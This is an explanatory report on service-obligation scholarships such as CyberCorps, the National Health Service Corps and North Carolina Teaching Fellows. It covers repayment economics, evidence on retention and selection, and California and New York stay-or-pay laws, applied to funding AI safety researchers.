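# Service-obligation scholarships and what they show about funding AI safety researchers

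## How a service-obligation scholarship works

A service-obligation scholarship is a contract in which a funder pays for someone's education or training and the recipient agrees to work afterwards, for a set time, for employers the funder approves. Recipients who do not do the work must repay the money. Governments use such contracts to fill jobs that pay less than the same skills earn elsewhere. The contracts are used to recruit doctors for rural clinics, teachers for poor districts and, in the United States since 2000, cybersecurity staff for public agencies. The duty to work is called the service obligation, and a job that counts towards it is called a qualifying job.

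Funders of AI safety research face a similar problem. Training a researcher is costly and can take years, and a person who can study how an AI model goes wrong can often get a better-paid job making models more capable. A foundation or ministry that pays for a doctorate has no say in which job the graduate takes. A service obligation would give it some say, at least for a few years. But the obligation might put off good candidates, or the funder might pay for work that recipients would have done anyway.

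### The researchers and their employers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A researcher might design a training method that rewards a model for admitting a mistake, or examine a model's internal workings for signs that it has learned an unintended goal. Evaluation research is work on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Typical tests measure whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, or whether it behaves worse when nothing in the test shows that people are watching. Many researchers do both.

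Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ many AI safety researchers and generally pay the most. Governments run testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Non-profits such as METR test models from outside the companies, and universities employ professors and train doctoral students. Anyone writing a service obligation for this field would have to decide which of these employers count. Frontier labs are the hardest to decide on because they do a great deal of alignment research but also offer the better-paid work that the funder is trying to compete with.

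### CyberCorps, step by step

The nearest existing model is the US CyberCorps Scholarship for Service. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, runs it with the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. By 2022 the programme had awarded about $621 million in scholarships to more than 4,700 students, according to *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. In 2026 NSF renamed the programme CyberAICorps and widened it to cover the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. NSF announced the first awards under the new name on 28 July 2026.

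The current terms appear in NSF's 2026 call for proposals from universities, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*. A federal rule on deferral and repayment (NSF, 2023) and the statute, the U.S. Code's *Federal Cyber Scholarship-for-Service Program*, provide further details.

**Selection.** NSF gives universities grants of up to $2.5 million each over three years, and the universities choose the students. According to NSF's *FAQ* on the 2026 call, 106 institutions participate. Students apply through their own university and sign the service agreement when they are accepted, according to the *Scholarship for Service (SFS) FAQs* from CISA, the federal government's civilian cyberdefence agency. Applicants must be US citizens or permanent residents. Most are in the last two years of a bachelor's degree, in a master's programme or in a research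 doctorate. Universities select on merit, regardless of financial need.

Applicants must also demonstrate a commitment to a career in AI or cybersecurity. Because CyberCorps both selects people for commitment and obliges them to serve, it is hard to tell whether the selection or the obligation produced a good result. In spring 2026 the agencies began requiring new scholars, including those on older grants, to have a plan for gaining skills in both AI and cybersecurity, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026).

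The scholarship pays a stipend of $27,000 a year to undergraduates and $37,000 to graduate students. It also covers tuition and mandatory fees, and provides $6,000 a year for professional expenses such as conferences, books, certifications and a laptop. Scholars pay for housing and meals out of the stipend. They can receive at most three years of support, and a doctorate usually takes longer, so the scholarship can fund only part of one.

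During the scholarship, students must take summer internships in AI or cybersecurity. A government organisation has to offer and pay for each internship, since universities may not use grant money for it. Internships at CISA last at least ten weeks. Many internships, and the jobs that follow, need a security clearance, so scholars agree in advance to a background investigation.

**Finding a job.** Scholars look for their own jobs. OPM runs career fairs and circulates vacancies, and agencies can hire scholars without the usual open competition. The qualifying employers are:

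- federal executive agencies;
- Congress and its offices;
- interstate agencies, and state, local and tribal governments;
- non-profits affiliated with state, local or tribal governments that count as critical infrastructure;
- universities in the programme, for scholars who teach cybersecurity.

The programme office must approve the post. By statute, at least 70% of scholars should go to federal executive agencies and at most 10% to teaching posts, although the agencies have suspended these quotas for now. A job at a frontier lab or at most of the independent non-profits that test AI models would not qualify, but a post at the US government's AI testing centre could qualify. The American contract therefore covers only a small part of the alignment and evaluation field, and a private funder copying it would need a different list of eligible jobs.

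A graduate has 18 months to start a qualifying job and five years to finish the service, both counted from the end of the scholarship. The NSF director can extend the five years for further study, family or medical leave, military service or other exceptional circumstances. In late 2025, OPM planned a mass extension after federal cutbacks left many graduates without jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025).

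Scholars must work for at least as long as they held the scholarship. OPM's *CyberCorps®: Scholarship for Service (SFS) Program Information and Guidance* (2020) required one calendar year of work for each academic year of support, with a minimum of one year. Scholars were also expected to be ready to move anywhere in the United States, with no relocation money from the programme.

A scholar who leaves before completing one year of service owes the whole award. After a year, the debt falls in proportion to the service done. For example, a scholar who received $100,000 over two years, and so must serve for two years, would owe $100,000 after leaving at eleven months but $50,000 after leaving at twelve. Interest runs from the date of the award, so a graduate who never serves begins repayment with several years of interest already added.

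If a scholar does not pay at once, the debt is treated as a federal student loan, with a six-month grace period and the usual repayment plans. The university calculates and collects the debt, and the US Treasury takes over collection if the scholar does not pay. Scholars owe no penalty on top of the award, apart from interest and, if they default on the loan, collection costs. They can also become liable by failing their courses, dropping out, or not sending in yearly proof of employment.

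### Three alternatives to binding students

A loan repayment programme pays off the student debt of trained people who take a qualifying job. Recipients usually promise some service, as scholarship holders do. The US National Health Service Corps, which sends clinicians to areas that lack them, runs both a scholarship and a loan repayment programme under one set of federal regulations, eCFR's *National Health Service Corps Scholarship and Loan Repayment Programs*. A scholarship holder signs years before seeing the job, when the funder does not yet know whether the student will finish the degree or be good at the work. Both sides know much more when they agree to loan repayment, but the money arrives too late to help anyone who could not afford to train. Loan repayment also attracts only people with debts, and many doctoral students in computer science have tuition waivers and stipends and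 may owe little.

Commitment-screened funding goes to people the funder judges likely to stay in a field, based on their past work, references and stated plans, but recipients have no enforceable duty to stay. Many AI safety fellowships work this way. A fellow who leaves for a product team a month after receiving the money owes nothing, so the funder bears the whole cost of a wrong guess. However, nobody stays in a research post merely to avoid a debt, and the funder does not have to track employment or collect repayments. Selectors need to be good at distinguishing committed applicants from those who have only learned how to appear committed on the form.

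A government can also hire people for a limited time. The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, plans to take on about 1,000 technologists a year for terms of one to two years, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Fortune (2025) reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reported that about 500 engineers had started by mid-November 2026. Fellows are paid as they work, and the government advances no money for a degree, so someone who leaves early has no scholarship to repay. Fixed-term posts depend on a supply of people who already have the skills. They also cost far more per year than a student stipend, though the employer gets a year of skilled work for each year it pays for.

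Agencies can use both approaches. In July 2026, OPM told them to fill technical jobs through both Tech Force and Scholarship for Service, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026).

### How a contract ends

A service obligation can end in service, buyout, default or release. In service, the recipient works the time owed. In a buyout, the recipient repays the award in money, at once or in instalments. Both count as "payback" because either one settles the obligation. A recipient who does neither defaults. In a release, the funder cancels all or part of the obligation. CyberCorps allows release for death, for permanent disability, and where enforcement would be impossible or unconscionable or would cause extreme hardship. Extending the deadline does not end the obligation.

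For its 2023 rule, NSF estimated how many CyberCorps scholars reach each outcome in a year. About 300 fulfil the obligation by working and 5 repay in a lump sum. Another 8 cooperate but cannot or do not pay at once, so they take on a loan, which counts as a buyout if they keep up the payments and a default if they stop. A further 5 neither cooperate nor pay, and their debts go to the Treasury. Release is also uncommon, since only 80 of the 4,709 scholarships awarded from 2001 to 2021 had ended in a full or partial waiver or had a request pending. The annual figures are NSF's own round estimates, made to calculate the rule's cost, but they suggest that buyout and default were rare while federal jobs were available.

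### Four measures of success

The completion rate is the share of recipients who finish the service they owe. Retention means staying in the intended work after the obligation ends. Added researcher-years are years of qualifying work that would not have happened without the funding. The last measure is the quality of the work done in those years. In AI safety, good work might be a test that other evaluators adopt or a training method that makes deployed models safer.

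The completion rate is the easiest of these to collect, because the funder already needs the records to know who owes money. But it can be high even if the scheme changed very little. Suppose 100 people accept a scholarship with a two-year obligation, 94 serve in full, and 6 buy themselves out at the start. The completion rate is 94%, and the scholars serve 188 years in total. If 60 of the 100 would have taken the same kind of job for two years with no obligation, they would have supplied 120 years anyway, so the funding added 68. If 85 would have done so, the funding added 18, with the same completion rate.

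This is a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who enters a programme rather than from what the programme does. It is likely to be strong wherever applicants must show commitment before they are accepted, as in CyberCorps. Even 68 could be too high. If an agency had a fixed number of posts and turned away equally good applicants to hire the scholars, the field gained fewer years of work than the scholars served.

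A high rate may also reflect little more than the size of the debt, since people will stay two years in a job they dislike if leaving would cost them $100,000. Whether they stay after the debt is gone is more informative, but CyberCorps has poor records of this. OPM's 2020 guidance required scholars to answer surveys for up to eight years after their service. GAO found that only 32% to 50% responded and judged the results unreliable. People who have left government have little reason to respond, so the results probably overstate how many stayed.

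Even with better response rates, estimating how many researcher-years a scholarship added would require comparing recipients with similar people who did not get it. Congress requires NSF to publish scholars' placement rates, job titles and salaries, how long they take to find a post, how long they stay in it, and how many obtain release. The list in the U.S. Code includes no comparison group and no measure of the work the scholars did. A low completion rate can also mislead, because a recipient who buys out returns the money with interest, and a funder that is free to spend it again can train someone else. CyberCorps universities cannot do that because the money they recover goes to the Treasury, apart from up to 5% for collection costs.

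## When it pays a recipient to repay instead of serve

A recipient with a better-paid offer elsewhere can work out roughly whether to take it. Leaving brings them extra pay for the years they would have served. In return they take on the debt and give up whatever they valued in the qualifying job besides the salary. A buyout pays when

G × T − V > A × m × r

where:

- G is the annual pay gap, the outside salary minus the salary in the qualifying job;
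- T is the number of years the recipient owes;
- V is the value, in money, that the recipient puts on the qualifying work itself over those years;
- A is the award, meaning everything the funder paid;
- m is the penalty multiplier, which is 1 if the funder claims only its money back and 3 if it claims triple;
- r is the interest factor, which is 1 with no interest and 1.12 if interest has added 12%.

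The right-hand side is the debt. On the left, V is the hardest term to estimate because only the recipient knows it. Someone willing to earn $50,000 a year less testing AI models for a government than building products has a V of $100,000 over two years. V is negative for someone who dislikes the qualifying job.

The formula leaves out what happens after the obligation ends. Two years at a company can bring promotions or shares that someone who joins later never gets, which makes repaying more attractive than the formula shows. A security clearance gained in service can raise later pay, which makes serving more attractive.

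### A two-year award against two salaries

Under NSF's 2026 terms, a master's student with a CyberCorps scholarship receives $43,000 a year in stipend and professional allowance. If tuition and fees add $20,000 a year, the award is worth $63,000 a year, or $126,000 over a two-year degree.

A scholar who repays by the university's deadline owes that sum without interest under Augusta University's *Service Agreement 2025* (2025), one of the contracts that CyberCorps students sign. If the scholar misses the deadline, simple interest at an assumed 8% a year would raise the debt to $141,120 at graduation, so r would be 1.12.

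Suppose the government post pays $90,000 and a frontier lab pays a research salary of $300,000 in cash. Shares in the lab would widen that gap. For other private jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for US information security analysts at $129,180 in May 2025. That median includes people with years of experience, so the gap for a new graduate is probably smaller.

| | Security analyst, $129,180 | Frontier-lab researcher, $300,000 |
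|---|---|---|
| Annual pay gap (G) | $39,180 | $210,000 |
| Pay gap over two years (G × T) | $78,360 | $420,000 |
| Debt, paid by the deadline | $126,000 | $126,000 |
| Result of buying out, if V is zero | $47,640 loss | $294,000 gain |
| Months of higher pay that clear the debt | 38.6 | 7.2 |
| The same, if tax takes a third of the extra pay | 57.9 | 10.8 |

Repaying to take the ordinary security job is a bad deal, because the extra pay would take more than three years to clear the debt, and the scholar could leave government work owing nothing after two. The extra pay from the frontier-lab job would clear the debt within a year, even after tax. Before tax, staying would be the better choice only if the scholar valued the government work at $147,000 a year.

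CyberCorps scholars owe a year of work for each year of scholarship, so the length of the award makes no difference to this comparison. With V at zero, a buyout pays whenever the annual pay gap exceeds the annual award, which in the example means any outside salary above $153,000. Scholars at more expensive universities need a higher outside salary for a buyout to pay. If tuition were $50,000 a year instead of $20,000, the salary would have to exceed $183,000, although the scholar would owe the same two years of work.

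Requiring more years of service for the same award makes repayment more attractive to the recipient. If the $126,000 award carried a four-year obligation, a scholar who left would owe the same debt but gain four years of higher pay. The outside salary at which leaving pays would fall from $153,000 to $121,500.

A new employer can offer to pay off the debt as a signing bonus. The recipient then compares only the extra pay with the value of the service work (V), and if V is zero, even the ordinary security job leaves them $78,360 better off. But the $126,000 debt is almost a full year's pay for a security analyst, so few employers would offer to cover it for a new graduate. For a frontier lab, covering it adds 21% to two years of salary, or about 32% if the lab also covers tax of a third on the payment. A lab that badly wants someone could easily pay that. The program would therefore lose some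 of the graduates labs want most and keep those they don't want, although it would get its money back.

CyberCorps halves a two-year scholar's debt at the first anniversary of service, which saves the scholar in the example $63,000. Each month of waiting costs $17,500 in lost frontier-lab pay, so waiting for the anniversary is worthwhile only for a scholar who has already served more than about eight and a half months. A scholar who receives the offer in month three does better to leave immediately.

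### How large the penalty should be

CyberCorps lets scholars repay the award as a loan, since few graduates with a good job offer have $126,000 in savings. Before NSF's 2023 rule, universities often could not arrange these loans because the debts exceeded federal limits on student borrowing. Those debts typically went to the Treasury as overdue. The rule lifted the limits for CyberCorps debts, which made it easier for people with little money to repay instead of serve.

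NSF considered giving scholars longer to complete their service instead, but decided against it partly because some would use the extra time to put off starting.

The National Health Service Corps is far harsher. A scholar who does not finish serving owes the government three times the award plus interest, reduced in proportion to the months served. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Health Service Corps* (2025), scholars owe a year of service for each year of support, with a minimum of two. Someone with a one-year award therefore owes two years, which halves the penalty per year of service, but it is still one and a half times the award for each year owed.

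Singapore's government pays for selected students' degrees and binds them to several years of public service. Graduates who break the bond repay the funding with interest. Interest adds proportionally more to the debt on a longer degree. At 10% a year, compounded, it would add about 16% to the two-year award in the example and about 28% to a four-year award of the same annual size.

The table applies each design to the two-year CyberCorps award, with a $90,000 government salary and V at zero.

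| Penalty design | Debt at graduation | Outside salary above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| Award only, paid by the deadline | $126,000 | $153,000 |
| Award as a loan at 8% | $141,120 | $160,560 |
| Award plus 10% compound interest | $145,530 | $162,765 |
| Three times the award plus 8% interest | $423,360 | $301,680 |

If tax takes a third of the extra pay, the first of these salaries rises to $184,500 and the last to about $407,500. The usual interest will not stop a frontier lab from hiring a scholar away. Triple damages might, but only if the salary it offers is below a certain level, and a lab could still pay the damages for someone it valued highly enough.

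### What truck drivers did

The best evidence that repayment terms change behaviour comes from the American trucking industry. *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017) studies a large company that taught thousands of new drivers a year to pass the commercial licence test. The course took two to three weeks and would often have cost several thousand dollars elsewhere. At first the company offered it free, with no obligation. It then introduced a contract under which drivers who quit in their first 12 months owed $3,500 to $4,000. Some years later it replaced this with an 18-month contract, under which the penalty for quitting started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 for each week worked.

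The company could not introduce the first contract everywhere at once, because each state had to certify it. Three training schools began using it in spring 2002 and a fourth that autumn, while a fifth never got approval. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare drivers who trained at around the same time under different terms. They also checked that a state's unemployment rate did not predict when its school adopted a contract. Their comparison is much stronger than one between people who chose to sign and people who did not, though it is not a randomised experiment.

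Both contracts reduced quitting by about 15%. Under the 12-month contract, the drop was largest in the second half of the year, and many drivers then quit as soon as the year was up. The formula predicts this pattern because a driver who wants to leave in week 48 can avoid the whole penalty by waiting a month. A CyberCorps scholar just short of the first anniversary has the same reason to wait.

The 18-month contract is harder to explain. It held drivers most strongly in the last six months, even though the penalty for leaving shrank each week. Hoffman and Burks suggest that drivers may have wanted to finish what they had signed, or may not have understood that the penalty was falling. If either is true of scholars, a service obligation could keep them longer than the debt alone would.

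Hoffman and Burks found little sign that the contracts attracted different people. Drivers who signed were no more productive than earlier recruits, and the company fired them at a similar rate. The contracts seem to have worked by changing what drivers did after training.

The company collected only about 30% of the penalties that drivers owed, even though it used collection agencies and reported unpaid debts to credit agencies. The formula should therefore use the amount a recipient expects to pay, not the amount in the contract. The US Treasury collects debts for CyberCorps, but if a private foundation recovered 30% on average, the $126,000 debt would cost a typical leaver about $37,800, plus damage to their credit record, and leaving for the ordinary security job would pay.

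Most of the truck drivers who left seem to have been getting out of work that did not suit them. In a survey of former drivers with a 25% response rate, only 12% had gone to another long-haul trucking job, while 48% had left trucking or were unemployed. An AI safety funder worries more about losing researchers to a rival employer offering three times the salary, and the effect of a penalty of a few thousand dollars on truck drivers is weak evidence about that case. Hoffman and Burks also suggest that contracts may have less effect in high-skill jobs, where workers may be better at renegotiating them.

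### The worry that penalties trap people

A penalty for leaving keeps people in bad jobs as well as good ones. In the study's simulations, both contracts raised the company's profits and made drivers worse off than they would have been with the same training and no contract. This does not show that they would gain from a ban on the contracts, since the company might then train fewer drivers.

Journalists found harsher cases. The Hechinger Report's *For would-be truck drivers, the road can be rough* drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former truckers, 15 of whom had gone through company training. Almost all of the 15 had meant to stay but left before their contracts ended. One driver had four days at home in four months, a quarter of what he said his contract promised. These interviews show that some people sign training contracts without knowing what the job will be like, though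 15 are too few to show how common such treatment is.

A research student signs years before starting the job and may come to think that their employer's approach to alignment is a dead end. Two more years of reluctant work would then do little for the field and would fill a post that someone better could take. An evaluator who believes that managers are burying a worrying result may want to resign, but a six-figure debt is a strong reason to keep quiet.

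Letting people move between employers removes much of the danger. CyberCorps scholars can serve at any approved agency, so a scholar with a bad manager can look for another post. National Health Service Corps scholars have less freedom to move because they must work full time in the areas of greatest need. For primary care doctors in the class of 2025, that meant sites scoring at least 19 on a 25-point scale of shortage. Clinicians in the loan repayment programme may work part time and in places with lower scores, so the scholars, who face triple damages, also have fewer jobs to choose from.

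### What the law allows private funders

California and New York, two states that matter to AI safety funders, have recently restricted contracts that charge workers for leaving, which critics call "stay-or-pay" contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) applies to contracts made from 1 January 2026. It bans any term in an employment contract that makes a worker pay a debt if their work with "a specific employer" ends. The ban also covers separate contracts that a worker must sign to get a job or other work relationship, fees for quitting, and terms that restart collection of an old debt when a worker leaves. Workers can sue on behalf of others in the same position. An employer that loses must pay each worker's actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

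There are exemptions for government loan repayment and loan forgiveness programmes, state-approved apprenticeships, some signing bonuses and contracts for housing. An employer may also recover tuition it paid for a degree that the worker can use elsewhere, on several conditions:

- the offer must be separate from the employment contract, and the degree must not be a condition of the job;
- the contract must state the repayment in advance, and it must not exceed what the employer paid for the degree;
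- the debt must fall in proportion to the time worked;
- a worker whom the employer dismisses owes nothing, except after misconduct.

An employer could not use this exemption to copy the public schemes. Triple damages would exceed the cost of the degree, and CyberCorps' rule that a scholar owes the full amount until the first anniversary would violate the requirement that the debt be proportional. The exemption covers tuition, so an employer probably could not use it to reclaim a living stipend.

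New York's Trapped at Work Act first took effect on 19 December 2025. According to Reed Smith's *New York amends the Trapped at Work Act to clarify employers' obligations*, the governor signed amendments on 13 February 2026 that delayed it by a year and narrowed its coverage from workers to employees. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibiting the use of employment promissory notes and other similar provisions* (2026), gives an effective date of 19 December 2026. Mondaq's *New York State Trapped At Work Act Amended And Effective Date Delayed* notes that the amendment's wording could instead mean the year runs from the February signing.

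Under the Act, an employer may not make a job conditional on the employee's promise to pay if they leave before a stated time. Employers may still recover tuition, fees and required materials for a qualification that is useful elsewhere, under conditions similar to California's. They may also reclaim bonuses and relocation money, unless they misrepresented the job or dismissed the employee for something other than misconduct. The state labour commissioner handles complaints, and fines run from $1,000 to $5,000, according to Goldberg Segalla's *New York State Amends "Trapped at Work Act"*.

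Neither text mentions research grants or scholarships, so whether they cover a funder that does not employ the recipient depends on their definitions. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) limit the ban to debts that an employee owes to an employer, or to the employer's agent or assignee. An independent foundation that pays for a student's doctorate therefore appears to fall outside it, but a foundation that ran the scheme on behalf of a particular lab might count as the lab's agent.

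California's definitions are broader. A "worker" can be anyone in a job training or skills training programme, and a "training provider" need have no connection with the employer. A fellowship that trained people itself and billed those who left one named institute would be at serious risk of breaking the law. A foundation that accepts work at any of thirty organisations has a much better argument that its contract is legal, because moving between them triggers no debt and no employer requires the contract. California's older rule against contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession would still apply, and a court could be asked to decide whether a large repayment has that effect.

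The California law also makes it harder for a lab that pays off a scholar's debt to recover the money if the recruit leaves after, say, six months. To use the exemption for signing bonuses, the lab must put the repayment terms in a separate agreement and give the recruit at least five business days to get legal advice. It cannot charge interest, and the amount owed must fall over a period of no more than two years. The lab must also let the recruit choose to receive the money at the end of that period with no duty to repay, but that option is of little use to someone whose scholarship debt is due now.

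## Who accepts a scholarship with an obligation

The size of the debt and the law on collecting it matter only after someone signs. An obligation also changes who signs, and it can do so in two opposite ways.

An obligation can deter people who do not want the work. A student who hopes to build products at a frontier lab has little reason to sign a contract that requires work at a government testing body, so the people who sign will be keener on the work than average. But an obligation can attract people who need money now and give little weight to a duty that starts years later. Someone who discounts the future at 20% a year treats losing $10,000 of pay in four years like losing about $4,800 today, and a student who is short of rent money may discount it far more. People who sign for this reason may be less keen on the work than those who could afford to refuse.

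Either effect can distort a comparison between recipients and everyone else. Suppose a scholarship raises anyone's chance of taking a qualifying job by 20 percentage points. Keen students' chances rise from 70% to 90%, and reluctant students' from 10% to 30%. If only the keen students sign, 90% of recipients take qualifying jobs against 10% of the others, and the scholarship seems to have raised the chance by 80 points. If only the reluctant students sign, because they need the money, the figures are 30% against 70%, and the scholarship seems to have lowered the chance by 40 points.

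Published figures often make it easy to mistake existing differences between students for effects of a scholarship. CERRA's *Teaching Fellows Data* covers a South Carolina scholarship for future teachers. Of the Fellows who started college in 2016, 73.6% graduated within four years, compared with 50.3% of all students who started at the same universities. The Fellows had won a competitive award and were probably stronger students before they arrived.

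Most people put off by an obligation never apply, so they are hard to count. Refusals give a partial count. When North Carolina revived a similar scholarship, it offered 110 awards for 2018–19 and 79 people accepted, according to an annual report by the North Carolina Teaching Fellows Program. The next year 101 of 133 accepted. Take-up has since risen. The state offered 530 awards for 2025–26, according to EdNC's *NC Teaching Fellows Program announces 530 award recipients for 2025-26*, and the UNC System, which runs the state's public universities, counted 498 acceptances. Some people may have refused because they chose another university.

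### The New York University experiment

Assigning aid by lottery removes the bias that arises when students choose their own. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied a lottery that New York University's law school used to assign two aid packages to a group of admitted students. The packages were worth the same amount, and both rewarded a career in public interest law, such as legal aid, which pays much less than corporate practice.

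Under one package, the student took out a loan, and the school paid it off if the graduate worked in public interest law. Under the other, the school covered tuition, and a graduate who did other work had to repay the school. In this report's terms, the first is a loan repayment programme and the second is a service-obligation scholarship. A student who cared only about money would have had no preference between them.

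The students did not treat the two packages as equal. Those with the tuition package took public interest jobs at a rate 36% to 45% higher than those with the loan package. When the school announced the lottery results before students decided whether to enrol, those offered the tuition package were also twice as likely to come.

Field attributes the difference to debt aversion, a dislike of owing money that goes beyond what the sum involved would justify. With the loan package, a student is in debt from the start and has to trust that someone else will repay it. With the tuition package, the debt appears only if the graduate leaves public interest work. That timing may also affect the choice of job, because a graduate with the tuition package would take on a new debt by accepting a corporate offer.

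The date of the announcement also affects how to interpret the result, because students who learned their package before enrolling could decide not to come. The two groups that enrolled may therefore have contained different kinds of people, and this selection could explain some of the gap in their later jobs. When students learned their package only after enrolling, the lottery divided people who were already there, so a gap in their jobs would have to come from the packages.

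Between these two designs, the experiment favours the scholarship. It does not show that a scholarship with an obligation beats a plain grant, because nobody in the lottery received a plain grant. *Constrained After College* (Rothstein and Rouse, 2007) comes closer to testing this by studying a highly selective university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. Debt had led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public interest work. A funder may therefore get some of the benefit by keeping students out of debt, more so with master's students than with doctoral students.

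### Do obligations attract people who need the money?

American doctors offer some evidence, since they often graduate with large debts and can choose between a strict scheme and a loose one. The strict one, the National Health Service Corps, repays up to $25,000 of debt a year. The loose one, Public Service Loan Forgiveness, cancels a borrower's remaining federal student loan debt after they make 120 payments while working for a qualifying employer. An estimated 68% of health system employers qualify.

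*Impact of Service-Based Student Loan Repayment Program on the Primary Care Workforce* (Davis, Meyers, Bazemore and colleagues, 2023) cites figures on what new medical graduates planned to do. Of the third with the most debt (more than $246,000), 48% intended to use Public Service Loan Forgiveness, compared with 16% of the third with the least (less than $160,000). Interest in the Corps and other federal service schemes was 2% to 3% regardless of debt. Financial need apparently didn't draw people to the stricter scheme as it did to the looser one, although the Corps' payments are also capped, so they cover a smaller share of a very large debt.

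Davis and colleagues then used survey answers from 10,677 family doctors about three years after residency. Of those with help from the Corps, 82.2% worked in settings that serve people short of medical care, compared with 24.2% of doctors using Public Service Loan Forgiveness and 19.5% of the whole sample. The Corps requires such work, so its high figure partly reflects that requirement, and they warn that doctors chose their own schemes. The low figure for Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which has looser terms, is more useful. Its users were only slightly more likely than the whole sample to work in these settings, as one would expect if most of them would have worked for a qualifying employer anyway.

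An AI safety funder would face the same choice when deciding which jobs qualify. If any job at a frontier lab counted, the scholarship would attract many applicants but change few careers.

### Teachers in North Carolina

The original North Carolina Teaching Fellows programme recruited nearly 11,000 high school students between 1986 and 2011. The state paid them $5,000 a year, later $6,500, for a four-year degree. They then had to teach in the state's public schools for four years or repay the money with 10% interest. The fullest account of how the programme chose them is the Public School Forum of North Carolina's *A Legacy of Inspired Educators* (2016). The Forum ran the programme and wanted it revived, so its praise should be read with some scepticism.

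Selection was competitive. The program received 47,611 applications and enrolled 10,708 students. Each year, 1,200 local volunteers sat on school district committees, regional panels interviewed 500 to 800 finalists, and a state commission made the final decision, largely on academic record. The commission also aimed to give at least 30% of awards to men and 20% to members of minorities. The average Fellow had a school grade average of 3.8 and ranked 14th in a class of 214.

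Henry, Bastian and Smith (2012), in *Scholarships to Recruit the "Best and Brightest" Into Teaching*, compared Fellows with the state's other teachers. Fellows had strong academic qualifications. They raised test scores more than other traditionally trained teachers did in high school and in third- to eighth-grade mathematics. They were also more likely to stay in public school classrooms for five years or more, but they were under contract for four of those years, so the obligation explains some of that difference.

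Fellows taught lower-performing pupils, but these pupils were less challenging than those other new teachers taught. Easier classes may have helped fellows to stay, but would have partly disappointed a funder that wanted people in the hardest posts.

The comparison cannot show how much the contract contributed, because Fellows were better students to begin with and received more training than their classmates. They entered their universities' teaching programmes in the first year instead of the third, attended extra seminars and spent a week touring the state's schools and industries. A grant with the same selection and training but no obligation might have produced equally good teachers.

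There are signs that the scholarship brought in new people. Henry told the Public School Forum that nearly all the Fellows in his university classes said they would not otherwise have been preparing to teach. One Fellow in the first class, who later ran a school district, had turned down a place to study architecture. These accounts come from people who benefited, and nobody checked them against a group of rejected applicants, but they suggest that a scholarship can attract people who had other plans.

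North Carolina also offers scholarships with a service obligation to older students who are training to run schools. *The North Carolina Principal Fellows Program* (2023), from the Education Policy Initiative at Carolina, finds that these Principal Fellows score higher on the licensing exam than other graduates of the same master's degree and are much more likely to become principals or assistant principals. On the job, they are at least as effective as other principals, and they do better on pupil absence, teacher retention and working conditions. Neither programme seems to have recruited mainly weak candidates who wanted the money. But both chose their recipients carefully, and a funder that accepted anyone willing to sign might get weaker ones.

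### Army officers and the people with the best offers

The US Army is also selective, and it loses many of the people it selects. It trains officers at West Point, its own university, and through the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) at civilian universities, where some students have scholarships lasting two, three or four years. It also runs short courses at Officer Candidate School, where many students come from the enlisted ranks.

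Wardynski, Lyle and Colarusso (2010), in *Towards a U.S. Army Officer Corps Strategy for Success*, ranked these groups by how long they stayed. Officers with four years of paid education, from either West Point or ROTC, were the least likely to remain, followed by those with three-year scholarships, those with two-year scholarships, and ROTC officers with no scholarship. Former enlisted soldiers were the most likely to stay. Since the mid-1980s, West Point graduates and officers with the longer scholarships had stayed at half to two-thirds the rate of former enlisted soldiers and ROTC officers without scholarships.

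The length of the obligation does not explain this order. According to Kent State University's *What is my Army service obligation to pay back any scholarship benefits*, ROTC scholarship holders owe four years and other cadets owe three, so the people who owed more service left sooner after completing it.

The officers who left were also, on average, the better ones. *Accessing Talent* (Wardynski, Lyle and Colarusso 2010), a companion study, compared officers' evaluation reports and selection for senior command. Groups that had faced tougher selection performed better, and scholarship officers' advantage was clearest in the more complex jobs. West Point was among the most selective routes, with about 11,000 applicants a year for 1,300 places, and 28% of each class left before graduation.

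Their explanation is opportunity cost, the value of the best job a person gives up by staying. The abilities that make a good staff officer also make a good manager, and employers pay for them. About 60% of scholarship officers commissioned in the late 1970s were still serving after eight years, compared with 40% of those commissioned by the mid-1980s, when companies had begun competing harder for educated workers. Selecting for talent raises G, the pay gap in the buyout formula, for the people the funder most wants to keep.

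Age may also explain part of the ranking. Four-year scholarships usually go to people leaving school, while someone who takes a two-year scholarship has already spent time at university and may have tried military training. Former enlisted soldiers know the Army best, and they are closer to a pension because of their earlier service. The Army figures can't be used to separate the effect of knowing the job better from the effect of having weaker outside offers.

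Signing late does not seem to be enough to keep officers in the Army. The Army also takes college graduates straight into Officer Candidate School and covers up to $80,000 of their student loans. These officers stayed at the lowest rate of any group through six years of service. Wardynski and colleagues attribute this to a short obligation of three years and very light selection.

A retention bonus can go mostly to people who already plan to stay. In 2007 and 2008 the Army offered captains $25,000 to $35,000 to serve three more years, at a total cost of $500 million. Of those who asked for the bonus in autumn 2007, 77% had already said they meant to stay, and Wardynski and colleagues found no evidence that it improved retention.

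### How universities choose CyberCorps scholars

Little is public about how CyberCorps universities pick their students. *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent* (Crawford, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, draws on interviews with professors who run the programme. Crawford contacted all 135 institutions then taking part, and 25 agreed to talk. Those 25 may run better programmes than the rest, and she did not interview students who had turned the scholarship down.

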